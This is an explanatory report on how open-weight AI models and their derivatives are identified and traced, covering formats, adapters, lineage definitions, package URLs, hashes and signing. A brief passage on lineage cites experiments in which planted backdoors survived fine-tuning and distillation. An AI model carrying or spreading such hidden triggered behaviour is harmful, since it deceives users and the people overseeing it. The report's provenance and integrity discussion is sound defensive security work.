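# How AI model weights, fine-tunes, merges, quantizations and adapters are identified and traced

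## Model files, how new models are derived from them, and what "the same model" can mean

Identifying and tracing AI models means establishing what a given model file is, who released it, and which earlier models it came from. This mainly concerns open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, the numbers learned in training, so that anyone can download, run and alter them. Much of this sharing happens on model hubs, sites that host models for download, the largest of which is Hugging Face. Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026) counted 505,277 active language models from 90,351 contributors on Hugging Face at the end of December 2025, in *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse*. People who download a model often compress it, train it further, mix it with another or rename it, and then upload the result. After several such changes, a user may have little more than a file name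 to identify the model by.

### What a release contains

A neural network turns input into output by multiplying and adding large arrays of numbers. The numbers are its weights, the arrays are tensors, and training sets the weights. A language model with seven billion weights stores them in a few hundred tensors, which take up 14 GB at the usual two bytes per weight. Developers save the weights repeatedly during training. Each saved state is a checkpoint, and a release is a checkpoint they chose to publish.

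To run a language model, software needs the weights, a configuration (the number of layers, their width and the number of attention heads) and a tokenizer, the table and rules that split text into the numbered units the model works on. Chat models usually also come with a chat template, which formats the turns of a conversation. Changing the tokenizer or template can change a model's behaviour a good deal even when the weights stay the same, so it matters whether "the model" means only the weights or the weights together with these other components.

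Two formats dominate, one of which is safetensors. According to the format description on docs.rs, a safetensors file begins with eight bytes that give the length of a header. The header lists the name, number type, shape and position of every tensor in readable text, and the raw numbers come after it. An older version of the page also describes an optional metadata entry for free-form text. A publisher could put the model's name or parent there, but the format doesn't require it. The configuration and tokenizer are stored in separate files alongside the weights. Publishers usually split a large model's weights at arbitrary points into several files, called shards.

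GGUF, which people use mostly to run models on their own computers, puts everything into one file. The specification, ggml's *gguf.md*, defines fields for the architecture, settings, tokenizer and chat template, followed by the tensors, which can use any of about thirty number types. Optional fields record the number of parent models and each parent's name, author, version and address. The compulsory fields are technical ones such as the architecture, so a valid GGUF file can omit the model's name and its parents.

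### Ways of making one model from another

In fine-tuning, a developer continues training a finished checkpoint on a smaller set of examples, such as legal questions with good answers. Every weight may change, and the new model is as large as the original. Continued pretraining is the same procedure with far more raw text, often to add a language or a specialist field. Developers sometimes also add tokens to the tokenizer, which changes the shape of the tensors that convert between tokens and the model's internal numbers.

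Other changes, such as converting the weights to a different file format, need no training. Conversion to GGUF usually renames the tensors and, for some architectures, reorders the rows inside them (the specification includes code for one such reordering in Llama models). Someone comparing the two files number by number would then find mismatches, even though the model behaves identically.

Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits. In a simple 4-bit scheme, a small block of weights shares one scale factor, and each weight becomes a whole number between −8 and 7. With a scale of 0.01, a weight of 0.0313 becomes 3, and the software reads it back as 0.03. The original weight can't be recovered from the 3, because many different weights round to it. The quantized model answers much as the original does, but its file has entirely different bytes.

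Merging combines the weights of several existing models into a new set, in the simplest case by averaging them. Pruning deletes weights, attention heads or whole layers, and developers often do some retraining afterwards to recover lost performance.

In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The student can have any architecture and usually starts from random weights, so it learns the teacher's behaviour without inheriting its weights. A developer can also start the student from a few of the teacher's layers, in which case it inherits those layers' weights.

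### Adapters

Full fine-tuning is expensive to store, because every customised version is a complete model. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed keeping the original weights frozen and training only a small correction. For a weight matrix W, the adapted matrix is

W′ = W + (α/r)BA

If W has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The rank r is small, and the constant α sets the strength of the correction. The product BA has the same shape as W, so the two can be added entry by entry. Training starts with random values in A and zeros in B, so BA is zero and the model is initially identical to the base model.

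B and A save space because they are narrow. A 4096 by 4096 matrix has about 16.8 million entries. At rank 16, the two small matrices have 4096 × 16 entries each, or 131,072 together, which is less than one per cent as many. Hu and colleagues shrank a checkpoint of GPT-3, OpenAI's model with 175 billion weights, from 350 GB to 35 MB by using rank 4 and adapting only some of the matrices. In *Heirloom* (2026), a paper on personalised models for phones, a rank-16 adapter for Qwen3-1.7B, a small model from Alibaba, has 17.4 million numbers, compared with 1.7 billion in the base.

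Anyone with both files can also compute W′ and save it as an ordinary full-size model. This is called folding or merging the adapter into the base, and it makes the model a little faster to run. As Hu and colleagues point out, someone who still has B and A can reverse the step by subtracting their product. To someone who has only the folded file, it looks like any other fine-tune in size and shape.

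An adapter's files contain a set of differences but none of the base model's weights that they apply to. According to Hugging Face's *PEFT checkpoint format*, the documentation for the most common adapter library, the adapter's configuration has a text field for the base model's name or location and another for its revision, which is empty in both worked examples. Hugging Face recommends filling in the name, but the minimum configuration leaves it out. When a user loads the adapter, the software either fetches whatever model it finds under the recorded name or, as Hugging Face's *Parameter-efficient fine-tuning* also allows, attaches the adapter to a model already in memory. The example configurations have no field for a digest of the base, a short cryptographic checksum that would identify its exact bytes.

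That leaves shape as the main safeguard against adding an adapter to the wrong base. *Heirloom* deals with a phone upgrade in which the new base has fewer layers, most of them of another type, so the old adapter has nothing to attach to. *Zero-Shot Adaptation of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning in Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that adapters for the image generator Stable Diffusion XL cannot be used directly on a smaller distilled variant for the same reason. These failures are visible, but when the shapes match, the adapter is added without an error.

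The best evidence on what happens when an adapter is applied to a different model with the same architecture comes from an experiment on image classifiers. In *Backbone-Specific LoRA Geometry*, Kawamoto, Watanabe and Kera (2026) took seven models of identical architecture that different groups had trained on different data, and trained adapters for each model on eight tasks. A model's own adapter raised its average accuracy from 59.9% to 90.3%. An adapter for the same task from one of the other six models changed accuracy by only about 0.2 percentage points on average.

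Kawamoto and colleagues offer an explanation. You can reorder the features inside an attention layer or flip their signs without changing the output, as long as you change the neighbouring matrices to match. The position of each feature therefore depends partly on chance during training, so a correction made for one model affects unrelated features in another. I expect language models to behave similarly because they use the same kind of layer, but the experiment covers only image models.

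An adapter can sometimes be used on a close relative of its exact base model. *ReLoRA* (2026) describes earlier work that applied existing adapters directly to an updated version of the same base, which avoids retraining but can reduce quality. GGUF's safeguard against applying an adapter to the wrong model is still only planned. The specification's section on adapters is a to-do note, and the first item on the ggml developers' wish list is to "match an existing model exactly, so that it can't be misapplied".

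### An invented family

Suppose a company called Fernhill trains a model, Larch-7B, from scratch and publishes it as three safetensors files. Other people then modify it.

| Model | How it came about | Compared with Larch-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Larch-7B-mirror | A user saves the same weights again as six files | Different files, every weight equal |
| Larch-Law-LoRA | A law firm trains a rank-16 adapter | Contains none of the base's weights and needs the base to run |
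| Larch-Law-7B | The firm folds its adapter into the base | Same shapes; the adapted matrices differ, the rest are equal |
| Larch-7B-v1.0-Q4_0.gguf | A hobbyist quantizes the base to 4 bits | One file of about 4 GB, weights roughly equal |
| Larch-Blend-7B | Someone averages two fine-tunes of the base, Larch-Chat-7B and Larch-Code-7B | Same shapes, most weights slightly different |
| Larch-Mini-1B | A start-up trains a small model from random weights on Larch-7B's answers | Different shapes, no weights in common |

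Whether the mirror is "the same model" as Larch-7B depends on why someone asks. A user who worries about tampering is asking about artifact identity, which is whether the downloaded files are exactly the ones Fernhill uploaded. The mirror's files are not, even though the mirror would give the same answers to every prompt. A user deciding whether to trust a file is asking about publisher identity, which is who released the file and vouches for it. A user who has heard of a flaw in Larch-7B, or of a condition in its licence, is asking about lineage, which is what other models descend from Larch-7B.

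Answering one of these questions settles little about the others. If a stranger uploads an exact copy of Larch-7B, the same artifact has a different publisher. A well-known company can also openly publish a model built on someone else's weights. In *Models don't have passports*, Chang, Shah and colleagues (2026) sorted 46 models from NVIDIA's Nemotron line by their documented base weights. Ten started from NVIDIA's own weights, nine from Meta's Llama and 27 from Alibaba's Qwen. NVIDIA released all 46, but anyone who took its name for the origin of the weights would be wrong about 36 of them.

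Lineage matters for security because some flaws carry over into models that others derive from the original. Chang and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which researchers planted backdoors, hidden behaviours that a trigger sets off, and found that they could survive fine-tuning. Specially built backdoors even passed from teacher to student in distillation. A new name and further training are therefore poor evidence that a model is free of its parent's flaws, although these experiments with deliberate backdoors do not show that ordinary faults persist in the same way.

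Ajibode and colleagues surveyed 50 people who publish models and 95 who build software with them. They found that 27.9% of the publishers and 31.4% of the users traced a model's lineage beyond its immediate parent. Publishers did so mainly for provenance and reproducibility, and users out of concern for quality and reliability. Only about 7% of the invited publishers and 5% of the invited users replied, so the percentages are rough.

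### Cisco's definition of a link

Testing for lineage requires a definition of descent. In 2026 the networking and security company Cisco published one, called the Model Provenance Constitution, as a companion to its Model Provenance Kit, a tool that compares models' weights. Cisco uses "provenance" to mean roughly what "lineage" means in this report. Ajibode and colleagues use the word more broadly, for a model's entire origin and history.

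Cisco links two models if at least one of five conditions holds:

- training of one started from a trained checkpoint of the other;
- one learned from the other by distillation;
- someone produced one from the other mechanically, by quantization, pruning, merging or format conversion;
- one is a byte-for-byte copy of the other;
- a chain of such steps connects them.

One list includes nine ways to derive a new model from an existing one: copying and reformatting, fine-tuning, continued pretraining, vocabulary changes, distillation, structural changes that keep some weights, quantization and compression, adapters, and merging.

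The eight exclusions are perhaps the more useful part, since they cover the similarities most easily mistaken for descent. An independent reproduction does not count as a descendant. Open LLaMA, for example, has the architecture and tokenizer of Meta's Llama 2, but its developers trained it from scratch. Different sizes in one family, such as Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B, and separately trained models with related names, such as Google's T5 and mT5, do not count either. Cisco also excludes a shared random seed, vocabulary or training objective, similar designs that different teams reached independently, and dimensions that happen to match.

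Most of the Larch family is easy to classify under these rules. The mirror is not a byte-for-byte copy, but it counts as a reformatted one. Larch-Law-LoRA contains nothing of Larch-7B, but Cisco explicitly includes adapters, which seems reasonable because the file is useless without its parent. Siblings are harder to classify. Larch-Chat-7B and Larch-Code-7B have a common parent, but neither descends from the other. If a chain of descent may change direction, the two are linked through their parent. But two unrelated models would then also be linked through any merge of them, which cannot be right. Cisco's summary of the Constitution has no explicit rule for this, and anyone applying it would do well to record "ancestor of" and "has a common ancestor with" as separate relations.

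Larch-Mini-1B is a hard case for Cisco's definition of provenance, "the verifiable derivation history of a model's trained weights", because it contains none of Larch-7B's weights. The argument for including it is that the teacher's weights produced the answers that shaped the student's weights. The same can be true of any text a model has written, but Chang and colleagues explain that Cisco counts formal distillation as a link and does not currently count training on synthetic data alone.

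Distillation is hard to separate from training on synthetic text. In textbook distillation, the student learns to match the probabilities that the teacher assigns to every possible next token. Synthetic text contains only the token the teacher picked, so each example carries less information, but training on enough of it moves the student toward the same probabilities. DeepSeek made DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B by fine-tuning a Qwen model on text from its own larger model, R1. The link to Qwen is not in dispute. How to classify the link to R1 depends on whether one goes by the word "distill" in the name or by the procedure, which was training on generated text.

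Researchers who map the model ecosystem have reason to use a narrower definition. For *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of Hugging Face, annotators marked a model as derived only if it reused another model's weights and added training, quantization or merging. Larch-Mini-1B would not qualify. The narrower rule is easier for outsiders to check, because they can compare reused weights with the originals. They can't do this for a student model of a different shape, which has no tensors matching the teacher's.

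A security team could reasonably want to count more models as related. If a fault can pass through a teacher model's outputs, the team will care about synthetic data whether or not anyone calls it distillation. It may also care about some of the models that Cisco excludes, such as two sizes of one family. These share no weights, but both may have the same problem if their developer trained them on the same poisoned data. Chang and colleagues account for this by treating data provenance, and the influence of models that generate training data, as categories separate from weight lineage. For a licensor, the answer depends on the wording of the licence, which can apply to Larch-Mini-1B if its terms cover a model's outputs but may not if they cover only copies and modifications of the weights.

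Cisco accepts three kinds of evidence for a link between two models: documentation from the releasing organisation that names the parent and the method, a direct check of the checkpoints, or a third-party analysis that is peer-reviewed or widely cited. If the evidence is ambiguous, Cisco labels the pair "independent". It argues that a false link does immediate harm, through a licensing accusation or a security alert, while manual review and audits will catch a missed one.

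The argument works well for accusations, but less well for a team that has just learned of a backdoor in Larch-7B and wants a list of everything that might contain it. A missed descendant stays in use, and the later review that Cisco counts on may never happen. The default also gives the same label to pairs that someone has investigated and found unrelated and to pairs whose history is unclear. A third label, "unknown", would distinguish them.

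## Names and addresses: repository paths, commits and package URLs

Anyone who wants to report a flaw in Larch-7B or check its licence first has to specify which model they mean. People nearly always do this with a name or an address, but most names and addresses can later refer to different weights, and the user may get no warning.

### Hub names, branches and commits

Hugging Face keeps each model in a repository, a folder of files with a change history maintained by the version-control program Git. The repository's name combines the owner's account name and the model's name, as in `Fernhill/Larch-7B`. Every upload creates a commit, a snapshot of the whole repository, which Git labels with a 40-character hash computed from the snapshot and its history.

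A branch, usually `main`, is a label that moves to the newest commit. A tag such as `v1.0` marks one commit. The owner normally leaves it there, but can delete it and reuse the name for another commit. Someone who downloads `Fernhill/Larch-7B` without specifying a revision gets whatever is on `main` that day, so two colleagues who download it a week apart may have different weights under the same name.

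The remedy is pinning, which means requesting a commit by its hash. Hugging Face's download library accepts a branch, a tag or a commit as the revision. A commit must be given as its full hash, not the seven-character abbreviation common in Git. Some software pins automatically. *model-hf 0.68.0*, a package for fetching models, converts branch and tag names into fixed commits before downloading.

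The hub also has a one-line address format. According to Hugging Face's *HF URIs*, `hf://Fernhill/Larch-7B@v1.0/config.json` refers to the file `config.json` at the tag `v1.0`. The part after the @ can also be a reference such as `refs/pr/3`, which stands for pull request 3, a change proposed to the owner. An address that begins with Fernhill's name can therefore lead to files that Fernhill has never accepted.

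Pinning to a commit doesn't work for Hugging Face's storage buckets, which have no commits, according to Apache's documentation for a storage library. The same library has a setting that replaces the public hub with another server, such as a company's internal copy, where `Fernhill/Larch-7B` may have different contents. Even on the public hub, an owner can delete a pinned repository, and a stranger may take over an abandoned account name.

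Companies often record the models they use in a private registry. A common program for this is MLflow, which data teams run themselves or rent from a cloud provider. According to Microsoft, a registered model in MLflow 3 on the cloud platform Databricks has a three-part name giving its catalogue, schema and model, such as `legal.contracts.larch_law`. Each name can have several numbered versions. Teams may also refer to a version by its stage, such as Production. In Databricks's interface, moving one version to a new stage can archive another, so "the production model" may refer to different weights on different days.

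Users have the least control over a model that runs only behind a company's API. They send a request with a name such as `larch-chat` and never see the files. The company decides which weights that name refers to and can replace them at any time. Some companies also offer dated names whose weights they promise not to change, but customers can check this only by looking at the model's answers.

### The parts of a package URL

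Security and licensing tools deal with packages from dozens of sources, each with its own naming habits. The package URL, or purl, is a common notation for all of them. Its creator is Philippe Ombredanne, who leads AboutCode, a group of open-source projects for tracking software, and the work goes back to at least 2017. A purl for the configuration file of Larch-7B looks like this:

```
pkg:huggingface/Fernhill/Larch-7B@7c1e0b52d9a84f36e2b7105c8d4f9a3be6120f47#config.json
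```

The full pattern, according to Ecma International's *Package-URL specification*, is `scheme:type/namespace/name@version?qualifiers#subpath`.

- The scheme is always `pkg`.
- The type is the ecosystem that the package comes from, here `huggingface`. It determines how to read everything to its right.
- The namespace is a prefix, such as the owner's account (`Fernhill`).
- The name is the package's own name (`Larch-7B`).
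- The version can be any string. Nothing in the syntax makes one version later than another.
- Qualifiers are pairs of the form `key=value`, joined by `&`, for details such as the address of another server. The example has none.
- The subpath leads to something inside the package, starting from its top folder.

The general package URL syntax requires only the scheme, type and name, so `pkg:huggingface/Larch-7B` is well formed even though it has no owner or version.

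Many characters in a package URL (purl) value need percent-encoding, so a slash inside a qualifier becomes `%2F`. A colon stays as it is, but some of the project's older examples encode the colon in a digest as `%3A`. A program that compared purls character by character would treat the two spellings as different packages. The standard requires software to reduce equivalent purls to one canonical form.

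Ecma International's *Package-URL Specification* (2024) was an unnumbered draft. Ecma, an industry standards body, adopted the final text as ECMA-427 in December 2025. In July 2026, `pkg` was provisionally added to the official register of URL schemes. According to AboutCode's *News*, the responsible committee has approved a second edition, which goes to Ecma's General Assembly in December 2026. The international standards organisation ISO has begun work on its own version, under the draft number 27056.

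Ecma International's *Package-URL (PURL) specification* (ECMA-427, 2025) contains the syntax and a template for defining types, but no types, so it does not settle how to name a model. The template has fields for the default repository, whether a namespace is allowed and whether letter case matters. The type definitions are in a public repository. Package-URL's *PURL Types* lists 38 of them, and anyone can propose another by submitting a definition file and a test file. Two tools can therefore both follow ECMA-427 and still treat a Hugging Face purl differently if one has an outdated definition of the type.

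### Three types that can name models

The `huggingface` type is for models on the Hugging Face hub, and `mlflow` is for models in an MLflow registry. The third type, `oci`, is named after the Open Container Initiative, which sets standards for registries of container images (programs packaged with everything they need to run). These registries can also hold other files, including models.

For years the Package-URL project kept its type definitions in one text file, with these rules:

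| | `huggingface` | `mlflow` | `oci` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default registry | Hugging Face's public site | None; the registry is the MLflow tracking server | None; the purl can include an address |
| Namespace | Account name, if there is one; case matters | Empty | None |
| Name | Repository name; case matters | Model name; keep the case on Azure ML, use lower case on Databricks | Last part of the repository name, in lower case |
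| Version | Git commit hash, in lower case | The registry's version number | SHA-256 digest, in lower case; compulsory |

The project has since moved from the text file to a separate JSON file for each type. In an October 2025 comment on kdeldycke's *Add PURL_TYPES and enforce validation of PURL types*, a proposed change to the project's code, a maintainer noted that the text file was deprecated. The JSON files take precedence wherever the two differ, so developers of purl software should check the table's rules against them.

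The `huggingface` purl type requires the version to be a commit hash, which is stricter than the general purl syntax. `pkg:huggingface/Fernhill/Larch-7B@main` is well formed but breaks this rule, because `main` is not a commit hash. The rule is useful because it excludes labels that can later point to a different commit.

A package URL (purl) can omit the model's owner. One of the purl project's examples is `distilbert-base-uncased`, an early model with no account in its name. Hugging Face's `hf://` format rejects such names, so a program can't turn every valid purl into a hub address just by rearranging the parts.

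### Purls for the Larch family

The purl for Larch-7B includes the account name and identifies an exact snapshot of the repository. If Fernhill corrects a spelling mistake in the repository's description, that creates a new commit and therefore a new purl, even though the weights are unchanged.

Larch-7B-mirror has the opposite problem. Its weights are equal to Fernhill's, but its purl has a different account, name and commit hash. The hash would differ even if the user had uploaded Fernhill's original files unchanged, because Git calculates it from the author, the date and the earlier commits as well as the files. Matching purls that include a commit refer to the same snapshot, but purls that differ may still refer to the same weights.

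One repository can also contain several versions of a model. The hobbyist who quantized Larch-7B to 4 bits might well upload 5-bit and 8-bit files next to it, and a purl for the repository covers all three. Adding a subpath singles one out:

```
pkg:huggingface/quantbench/Larch-7B-GGUF@b04f6d1983ce57a2904be81d6c3f7250ad18e9c3#Larch-7B-v1.0-Q4_0.gguf
```

This works for a single GGUF file, but one subpath can cover Larch-7B's three safetensors files only if Fernhill puts them in their own folder.

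A real example is `microsoft/deberta-v3-base`, a repository that offers a Microsoft language model in formats for several software frameworks, including PyTorch and TensorFlow. In issue 275 on the purl project's tracker, a user noted that the `huggingface` type had no way to distinguish these formats and proposed a qualifier with a fixed list of values, such as `distro=pytorch`. The list would also need values for the level of quantization to distinguish the hobbyist's 4-bit file from the 8-bit one, since both are GGUF.

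A purl doesn't record a model's parents. `pkg:huggingface/hale-moss/Larch-Law-LoRA`, with its commit, identifies the law firm's adapter. A person may guess the base from the word "Larch", but the firm could have chosen any name. To run the adapter, a user needs a second purl for the base, and the syntax has no place for one. Larch-Blend-7B would need two additional purls, one for each fine-tune that went into it. These relations have to go into a separate document, such as a bill of materials, that lists the purls and connects them.

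Suppose the firm also registers Larch-Law-7B, its full-size version, in MLflow on Microsoft's Azure cloud. The purl begins `pkg:mlflow/Larch-Law-7B@3`. The 3 is a count within the firm's workspace, and another firm could have its own version 3 of a model with the same name, so the purl needs a `repository_url` qualifier with the workspace's address. An outsider can't download anything with that address, because the server requires a login and permission, and MLflow has no public, uniform method for turning a purl into a download. Publishing the full purl also reveals the firm's Azure subscription number and the names of its resource group and workspace, which are part of the address.

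The `oci` type behaves differently when someone makes a copy. If Fernhill publishes Larch-7B in a container registry, its purl is (with the digest shortened):

```
pkg:oci/larch-7b@sha256:9f2c41d7?repository_url=registry.fernhill.example%2Fmodels%2Flarch-7b
```

If a stranger copies the package to another registry and keeps the name, the copy's purl is the same up to the question mark, because the same content has the same digest. Readers can therefore recognise the two copies as identical. But the main part of the purl omits the account name, so without the qualifier they can't tell whether a copy came from Fernhill or from the stranger. A `huggingface` purl always shows the account if there is one, but the purls of identical copies look unrelated.

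### Readable names and computed ones

*How PURL transforms OSPO operations* (Ombredanne, 2026) compares a hash to GPS coordinates and a purl to a street address. A street address is easy to read out and remember, and it stays the same when someone rebuilds the house. The comparison is less apt for the hash, because coordinates lead to a place, while a hash alone doesn't show where to find the file.

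The strongest practical argument for purls is that so much software already uses them. Ombredanne's list of adopters includes GitHub's dependency graph, Google's vulnerability database OSV and most tools that inventory software. Package-URL also lists package repositories such as crates.io, the main one for Rust programming. CVE, the standard record format for publicly known vulnerabilities, has had an optional purl field since version 5.2.0, according to *Adopt PURL Metadata* (Valentini, 2026), a plan to add purls to Fedora Linux. A security team that already searches by purl could look up Larch-7B like any other component, if someone had filed an entry for it. However, Ombredanne is promoting his own invention, and his list covers software in general and gives no figure for how many entries concern models.

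Ombredanne acknowledges quality problems with the purls in circulation. In a 2024 comparison of tools that inventory containers, some produced made-up package names and invalid purls, and a 2025 comparison by Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute again found inconsistent results. A readable name is easy to make up. For example, `pkg:huggingface/Fernhill/Larch-8B` passes a syntax check, but no such model exists. Ombredanne's remedy is a catalogue of purls known to exist, which tools can use to check their output. The sources he names for it include Maven, Rust and npm, all repositories of ordinary code.

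Version ranges are also a weak point for models, because commit hashes have no order. A security notice about a Python package can cover "everything before 1.11.1" in one line, and the purl project has developed a notation for such ranges, VERS, which the Ecma committee approved in October 2026. A notice about a backdoor in Larch-7B, however, would have to list every affected commit, or the software reading it would have to check the repository's history to find which commits came before the fix.

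An identifier computed from a file's content avoids several of these problems. Anyone who has the file can recompute it without contacting a hub, and it stays the same when an account is renamed or sold. It may be the only identifier available to a user who finds an unlabelled file on an old disk. But it is much stricter than most users need. Larch-7B-mirror would have different identifiers from the original because its owner split the weights into files differently.

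For most purposes it makes sense to use both a package URL (purl) and a digest. The commit hash in a `huggingface` purl already depends on the repository's contents, and an `oci` purl requires a digest. The purl project's text file also allows a `checksum` qualifier in the `generic` type, which is for packages that fit no other type. A useful report of a flaw in Larch-7B would include the purl with its full commit hash, so that readers can find the model, and a digest of each weight file, so that people with copies from elsewhere can check theirs.

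The format qualifier from issue 275 would make it easier to single out a file, but would not add a digest or a parent. Another *Proposal*, updated in March 2026, would create a purl type called `scid` for software components in general. Its qualifiers for language, edition, target environment and processor type suit a commercial program better than a set of weights.

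## Hashes, manifests and signatures

The digests mentioned so far come from a cryptographic hash function, which turns input of any length into a short output of fixed length. SHA-256, the usual choice for models, produces 256 bits, normally written as 64 characters. The digest of `abc` begins `ba7816bf`. Changing one letter gives an unrelated digest, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two different files with the same digest. If a file's digest matches the one Fernhill published, the user can treat the file as identical to Fernhill's.

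However, the comparison is only as trustworthy as the published digest. An attacker who can replace a file on a hub can probably also replace a digest listed next to it. A signature solves this problem by tying the digest to the publisher.

### Why one digest is not enough

Larch-7B consists of three weight files, a configuration, a tokenizer, a chat template and a README. Fernhill could pack them into one archive and publish its digest, but users would need all 14 GB to check any part of it, and correcting the README would require a new archive. If Fernhill instead signed each file separately, users could mix signed files that don't belong together, as Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) points out. For example, an old tokenizer combined with new weights would pass every check.

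A manifest avoids both problems. It lists every file with its digest, and the publisher signs the list. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from an industry group, recommends this approach partly for speed, since a computer can hash many files in parallel. Users can also check just the files they need, which helps when a repository offers one model in several formats. Hashing the manifest gives a root digest, a single value that stands for the whole release. Changing any listed file changes its digest and therefore the root digest.

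### Signing and verifying a model

The main format for signed manifests is OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), named after the Open Source Security Foundation. Google (2025) announced in April that it had worked with NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer on the first stable version of a signing library. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) described the format in June. OMS puts the signature in a separate file, often called `model.sig`, so it works with any model format and leaves the original files unchanged.

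Fernhill would sign Larch-7B as follows:

1. The software hashes every file in the model's folder, apart from any that Fernhill excludes. It can hash a large file in sections.
2. It writes the file names and digests into a manifest.
3. It puts the manifest into an in-toto statement. In-toto is a general format for claims about software. A statement has a subject (the thing the claim is about, with its digest), a predicate (the claim) and a predicate type, which tells software how to read the claim.
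4. It signs the statement and stores statement and signature together in an envelope.
5. It adds whatever a user needs to check the signature, such as a certificate, and saves the result as a Sigstore bundle.

The bundle is small. IBM's signature for a 17.6 GB model takes up 11.1 kB.

Step 4 uses a pair of keys. Fernhill keeps the private key and signs with it, and anyone with the public key can check the signature. Users also need a reliable way to learn that the public key is Fernhill's, which a certificate provides by having an authority they already trust confirm it. With or without a certificate, anyone who steals the private key can sign in Fernhill's name.

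Sigstore, an open-source signing service, removes the need to store a key for years. According to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, the developer or an automated training job first proves its identity through an existing account. Sigstore then issues a certificate that lasts just long enough to sign one model, and records the signature in a public log that nobody can edit. The log entry lets users check the signature after the certificate has expired. If someone at Fernhill monitors the log, they can also spot signatures under Fernhill's identity that it didn't make.

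To verify the model, a user supplies the files, the signature and the identity they expect. The software checks that the signature is valid and comes from that identity, then hashes the files again and compares the results with the manifest. Red Hat tried this on a small IBM model. The check succeeded on the original files and failed after Red Hat deleted `config.json`.

Verification can mislead users. According to Sigstore's *Releases*, the command-line program in version 1.0 reported success even when verification had failed, which version 1.0.1 fixed. Version 1.1.0 added an option to ignore files that are in the folder but not in the manifest. This is convenient for someone who keeps notes next to a model, but it would also let an attacker add a second set of weights that some software might load instead of the signed one. The same version began recording which files the publisher had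 excluded, so users can see what the signature doesn't cover.

### What a valid signature proves

Successful verification shows that someone in control of a particular key or account signed a list of digests, and that the files on disk match that list. With Sigstore, the log also shows when the list was signed. Signing removes the risk of a distributor altering a model only for users who run the check and know which identity to expect, though the Coalition for Secure AI concludes that signing "completely eliminates" the risk. IBM, for example, signs its Granite models as `Granite.Preview@ibm.com`. If a user copies the expected identity from the download page, an impostor can pass the check by putting their own address there.

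A valid signature doesn't show that the weights are safe. If Fernhill's training data contained a backdoor, Fernhill would sign the backdoored model and every copy would verify. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) notes that integrity checks cannot rule out such hidden behaviour. The Coalition for Secure AI warns that an insider could alter a model between the end of training and its publication, and recommends signing at both points.

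A valid signature also doesn't show that the signer made the model. A stranger can download Larch-7B and publish a valid signature for it under their own name. Fernhill's earlier log entry would be evidence against a claim of authorship, but the software doesn't search for such entries. Legitimate publishers also sign other people's work. NVIDIA illustrates the "Signed" badge in its NGC catalogue with a page for Meta's Llama 3.1. The badge shows only that the files are the ones NVIDIA published.

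If the README says that Larch-7B was trained only on licensed text, a signature over the README fixes the wording and shows who signed it, but the claim may still be false. The Coalition for Secure AI's answer is reputation, since users can stop trusting a signer they catch lying. This works for a company with a reputation to protect, but an anonymous uploader can open a new account. The same problem weakens Google's (2023) argument that a tampered model with a valid signature can be traced straight back to the attacker.

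### Changes that break the digest

Suppose Fernhill signs all the files in Larch-7B, including the README. A user then checks various altered copies against that signature.

| Change | Learned values | Digests of the weight files | Fernhill's signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct a spelling mistake in the README | Same | Same | Fails |
| Save the weights as six files (Larch-7B-mirror) | Same | All different | Fails |
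| Convert the weights from 16-bit to 32-bit numbers | Same | All different | Fails |
| Rewrite the chat template | Same | Same | Fails |
| Change a single weight | One differs | One differs | Fails |
| Fold in the law firm's adapter (Larch-Law-7B) | The adapted matrices differ | Different wherever a file contains an adapted matrix | Fails |
| Quantize to 4 bits | Nearly all rounded | One new file | Fails |

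The signature fails in every row, although the first three changes don't affect the model's behaviour. The number conversion is harmless if Larch-7B uses bfloat16, a common 16-bit type, because the software only adds sixteen zero bits to each number. The file doubles in size, and removing the zeros restores the original. Converting from float16, another 16-bit type, to bfloat16 would lose precision, because bfloat16 keeps fewer significant digits.

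Users can compare the manifests line by line to see which files differ. If only the digest of the README or the chat template differs, the weights are unchanged, though a different chat template may change how the model behaves. If a weight file's digest differs, the digest doesn't show whether one number was altered or the entire model was replaced.

Publishers can leave the README out of the signature so that they don't have to re-sign after every spelling correction. Sigstore's *model_signing* documentation includes an example that does this. But anyone handling the files can then change the README undetected, and on Hugging Face that file normally contains the licence and the declared parent model. IBM may have included the README in its signature for *granite-4.1-8b*. In mid-2026, the file list on the model's page dated the README and the signature about a month later than the weights,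 which would make sense if IBM signed again after editing the README.

Larch-Law-LoRA is missing from the table because the adapter changes none of Larch-7B's files. A user who runs the two together can verify the base model successfully even though the adapter alters most of its answers, so the adapter needs its own signature.

### Hashing tensors instead of files

Hashing the numbers inside the files would solve the mirror problem. Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) mentions tensors as a possible unit for hashing, but the library can hash only whole files and sections of files.

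Sharif (2026), in *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle*, gives a formula for a tensor digest:

weight_hash = SHA-256(all weight tensors, joined in canonical order)

For large models, Sharif proposes hashing each tensor separately and combining the results in a Merkle tree. Software hashes the digests in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until only one digest, the root, is left. A publisher can then prove that a tensor belongs to the model without supplying the other tensors. In a model with 300 tensors, the proof contains at most nine other digests.

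Sharif's document is an Internet-Draft, a working paper that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many internet standards. It is not an IETF standard, and its "Standards Track" label shows only what the author intends it to become. Sharif, of the company CyberSecAI, is the sole author. This first version appeared on 31 March 2026 and expired on 2 October 2026.

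The formula also omits details that two programs would need to agree on. Sharif doesn't define the canonical order, so one program might sort tensors by name and another by position in the network. The formula covers the numbers but not the tensors' names or shapes, so a 2 by 6 matrix and a 3 by 4 matrix with the same twelve numbers in the same order would have the same digest. A usable standard would have to include names and shapes, along with rules for number types, such as converting everything to 32 bits before hashing, and for tensors that a model uses twice, which some programs store once and others twice.

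With those rules, Larch-7B, its mirror and the 32-bit copy would all have the same tensor digest. An unquantized GGUF version would match only if the software first translated the tensor names and reversed any reordering of rows. Larch-Law-7B and the 4-bit file would still not match Larch-7B, because their weights have different values.

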